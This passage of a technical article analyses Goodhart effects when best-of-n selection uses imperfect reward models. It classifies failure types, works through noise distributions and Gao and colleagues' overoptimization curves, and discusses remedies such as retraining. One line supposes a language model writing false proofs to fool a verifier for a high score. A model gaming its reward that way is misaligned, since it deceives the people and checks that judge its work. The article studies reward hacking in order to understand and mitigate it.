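- **Regressional.** This is the selection for noise described earlier, as when a reward model picks an answer that it slightly overrates. Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model has normally distributed noise. They say that no one can avoid this effect, because every inexact measure departs from the goal in the tail.
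- **Extremal.** The relation between proxy and goal at ordinary proxy values fails at extreme ones. In "model insufficiency", the proxy is a simplification that works only where the data were, as when a reward model learns from short answers that longer is better and applies this to very long ones. In a "change in regime", the relation itself is different beyond some point, as when the highest scores all go to an odd kind of answer that the reward model misjudges.
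- **Causal.** Someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link. A developer might notice that long answers score well and instruct the language model to write at length. Answers that used to be long because they had more to say are now long for no reason.
- **Adversarial.** Another agent exploits the proxy for its own ends. A language model that wanted a high score might write false proofs designed to convince the verifier.

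Best-of-n selects among answers without changing how the language model writes them, so it cannot produce a causal effect in this sense. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that selection based on a mistaken causal theory leads to regressional or extremal effects instead.

An extremal effect doesn't require an unusually large score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a model that writes one of three answers:

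| Answer | Probability | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Reward and quality are positively correlated across the model's answers. Under best-of-n, expected quality is

0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ.

Gold reward rises from 0.743 for a single draw to 0.844 at n = 4, and from n = 19 onwards it is below its starting level. The bad answer's proxy reward is only 0.02 higher than the good one's, but best-of-n selects the highest proxy reward, so it picks the bad answer over the good one whenever both are drawn.

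### What α and β might measure

Gao and colleagues connected these types to the formula they fitted to their gold curves, d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to d. If α is smaller than the slope of proxy reward, gold reward lags behind from the start, and they interpret this gap as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They expect extremal Goodhart to account for most of the β term and for the decline, because selection moves towards answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. On this reading, the smaller β of larger reward models means they are more robust.

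Gao and colleagues also discuss causal Goodhart, in a looser sense than Manheim and Garrabrant's. Suppose informative answers tend to be long, and the reward model learns to reward length. Selection then produces longer answers that aren't correspondingly more informative. They expect this to look like regressional Goodhart in the gold curve, so a low α could result from either. They doubt their models were capable of adversarial behaviour.

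This interpretation is inferred from the shape of the curves, and no experiment in the paper tests it. It also assumes the noise is well behaved, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of noise could be responsible.

The interpretation works fairly well when we check it on the earlier example of overlong answers, where we know the cause of the decline. In that example, proxy reward is A + L and gold reward is A − 0.3L². Going from one sample to 100 widens the gap between them by 2.6 points. About 1.8 of these come from the bonus for length, which acts like independent noise, and 0.8 come from the growing harm of excess length. The fitted curve, d(1.03 − 0.28d), puts these two parts at 1.6 and 1.0 points.

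The interpretation fails for exponential noise. In the earlier example with variances of 1, gold reward levels off at 1. Yet up to n = 1,000 its curve stays within about 0.06 of

d(1.09 − 0.28d).

The value of β is the same as for overlong answers, although the error is independent of quality. The two cases differ only at larger n. At n = 60,000, this formula predicts a gold reward of 0.65, while the true value under exponential noise is still 1. The curves that Gao and colleagues measured followed their formula up to that n, which is evidence against exponential noise as the explanation but not against noise with heavier tails.

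A reader raised a similar doubt in an online discussion of the paper, asking why Goodhart effects should separate so neatly. The reply was that the effect of noise can be separated cleanly if the noise meets the paper's assumptions, and that the rest is somewhat blurry.

### Three meanings of "regressional"

The narrowest meaning of "regressional" requires normal noise, or noise that is similarly well behaved, so none of the observed declines is regressional in this sense. It doesn't settle what to call independent noise that does cause a decline, such as the rare glitch in the earlier example. Manheim and Garrabrant suggest an answer in their discussion of overlooked causes of a metric. If the overlooked cause has the same distribution as the error the observer assumed, it makes the regressional effect worse. If its distribution is different, the result is model insufficiency, a form of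 extremal Goodhart. By this rule the glitch is extremal, even though it affects good and bad responses alike. The classification also depends on what the developer expected, since a developer who knew about the glitch would have assumed the right distribution.

A second meaning of "regressional Goodhart" covers all independent noise, however heavy its tail. Thomas and Kwa use the term this way in their online essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (2023) and its technical sequel, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. They assumed independence because they wanted to study regressional Goodhart. Under this meaning, a decline can be regressional as long as gold reward doesn't fall below the level of a single draw.

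The disadvantage is that one name then covers both noise that never lowers gold reward and noise that eventually cancels the whole gain. El-Mhamdi and Hoang avoid this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) by naming the outcome instead of the cause. They call Goodhart's law very weak when the noise is normally distributed. They call it strong when the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, because proxy and goal are then negatively correlated among the highest proxy values.

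In its broadest sense, regressional Goodhart covers any loss from selecting on an imperfect proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant's informal definition allows this, since they say that selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal, which can be a systematic bias. The term "winner's curse" is used just as broadly here. It comes from auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Khalaf and colleagues apply it to reward hacking in best-of-n generally, and one of their demonstrations uses a proxy whose ranking they deliberately reversed among the top responses.

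The winner's curse explains why the winning answer is worse than its score suggests, but the Gaussian case shows that the curse alone doesn't make gold reward fall. Also, if every decline counts as regressional, the term "regressional" no longer helps identify the cause.

The second meaning is the most useful for diagnosis, because the comparison with a single draw can rule it out for some declines.

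### Classifying the mechanisms

The table classifies the errors described in earlier sections. The judgments in its last column, about which errors would differ between reward models or respond to new labels, come from reasoning rather than experiments.

| Error | Gold curve | Can it fall below a single draw? | Type | Would averaging models or more data help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian noise | Rises more and more slowly | No | Regressional on every meaning | Both help if the noise comes from chance in training |
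| Independent exponential noise | Levels off | No | Regressional on the two broader meanings | As above |
| Rare independent glitch | Rises, falls, then rises again | No | Regressional or extremal, depending on the meaning | Averaging helps if models have different glitches |
| Independent heavy-tailed noise | Rises, then can fall back towards its start | No | As above | A median of several scores is safer than a mean |
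| Length preference with jointly normal length and quality | Rises, falls or stays flat throughout | Yes, if score and quality are negatively correlated | Regressional if length is unrelated to quality; otherwise closest to Gao and colleagues' causal type | Data in which length and quality come apart would help |
| Preference for length that harms answers in excess | Rises, then falls | Yes | Extremal, through model insufficiency | Labels on very long answers would help; averaging won't if all models share the preference |
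| Rare bad answers with very high scores | Rises, then falls | Yes | Extremal, through a change in regime | Labels on such answers would help; averaging helps only if models disagree about them |
| Wrong answers with more widely spread scores | Rises, then falls, if correct answers have the higher mean | Yes | Unclear | Both help if chance in training causes the extra spread |

The warning about means applies to the heaviest tails. If five reward models have independent Cauchy errors, the mean of those errors has the same distribution as each one, so averaging the models would not reduce the noise.

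### Errors that fit more than one type

Unequal spread resembles regressional Goodhart because the reward model can be right on average about both correct and wrong answers, and the selected answer has a large positive error. It also resembles extremal Goodhart because, beyond some point, a higher score is evidence that the answer is wrong. Even the second meaning of regressional Goodhart excludes unequal spread, since the error depends on quality. Describing the spread is more informative than classifying it as one type of Goodhart.

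Kwa and colleagues use another example, in which the spread of the noise varies with gold reward, to show that their favourable result for light-tailed noise requires the noise to be independent of gold reward. Gold reward is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model is exact when gold reward is below −1 or above 1, and in between it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The error therefore averages zero at every level of gold reward. They state that the average gold reward of responses scoring above a threshold on the reward model tends to 0 as the threshold rises.

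The limit is actually 1. A response with a gold reward near 1 needs less noise to reach a very high score than any other response in the noisy range. With normal noise, this advantage grows without limit as the threshold rises. Their main point still holds, because gold reward would have no upper limit if the noise were independent.

The gold curve in this example peaks at about 0.6 near n = 7, falls to about a third by n = 100, and then climbs very slowly towards 1. If the same noise affected every response, gold reward at n = 100 would be 1.12. Making the reward model perfect on the best and worst responses makes selection much less effective, because excellent responses no longer get the upward errors that could lift their scores above those of overrated ordinary ones. The curve falls but stays above its starting value, so dependent error can also pass the test for independent noise.

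A reward model's preference for length can cause a different type of Goodhart effect as n grows. Suppose length has no effect on quality up to 500 words and makes answers worse beyond that. At small n, most selected answers are of ordinary length, and the reward model's bonus for extra words acts like independent noise. At large n, many selected answers are too long, and the same bonus causes extremal Goodhart. Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate both the extremal and the causal type.

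Chance errors on unfamiliar answers can also be classified as either regressional or extremal. If these answers are no better or worse than others on average, the error can be independent of quality, which makes it regressional by Thomas and Kwa's definition. Gao and colleagues, however, count failures outside the training distribution as extremal.

### Which published curves can independent noise explain?

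Comparison with a single draw rules out independent noise for few of the published curves. The clearest case is the collapse that Yu and colleagues measured on BIG-Bench Hard. The comparison also rules out independent noise in the runs where Khalaf and colleagues saw gold reward fall from the second sample onwards, unless sampling error produced the initial drop. Independent noise could still explain the declines on GSM8K and MATH-500, because the accuracy of a single draw is missing.

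Gao and colleagues' formula would fail the test at large enough d, but not necessarily within the range they measured. Over that range, heavy-tailed independent noise could produce a similar curve.

### How the diagnosis affects the repair

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It calls regressional Goodhart the easiest type to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. With Gaussian noise, this correction lowers the estimates without changing how the responses rank, so the highest-scoring response is still the best choice.

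When the scoring errors are rare glitches, the correction does change which answer is chosen, because it discounts scores so high that a glitch probably caused them. To apply it, the developer has to know how common such errors are among the top-ranked answers. This is harder to learn when the errors are extremal, because comparisons between ordinary answers may contain no sign of them. To measure their frequency, people would have to judge answers that win at large n.

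Kwa and colleagues note that transforming a heavy-tailed reward into a light-tailed one can sometimes prevent catastrophic Goodhart in reinforcement learning. This wouldn't help with best-of-n if the transformation preserved the order of the answers, because best-of-n would still select the same ones.

Another remedy is to retrain the reward model periodically on fresh human comparisons. Gao and colleagues analysed this for reinforcement learning, where their gold curves followed a different formula with its own coefficients:

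R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Suppose that training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. One round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so all k rounds together give

d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to gold reward and leaves the α term unchanged. Gao, posting as leogao on the Alignment Forum, summarized the prediction by saying that retraining reduces extremal but not regressional Goodhart.

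The argument assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add across rounds. The second assumption is plausible for reinforcement learning, where KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues expect the result to fail beyond some number of rounds, because their formula breaks down at very short distances.

The same algebra applied to the best-of-n formula gives d(α − βd/k), which would make the peak k times as high. That is too optimistic, because repeated selection would first require training the language model to imitate the winners, and distances don't add up in the same way. With an unchanged reward model, choosing the best of 10 winners that were each the best of 10 is equivalent to best-of-100, which has a distance of 1.90, while two separate rounds of best-of-10 would add up to 2.37. Each round also leaves less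 variety among the answers, so there is less to gain from the next.

The prediction that regressional losses remain follows from holding α constant. In practice, fresh comparisons could also make the reward model more accurate on ordinary answers, and a newly trained model would make different chance errors from the previous one. Both changes could reduce the loss that Gao and colleagues attribute to α.
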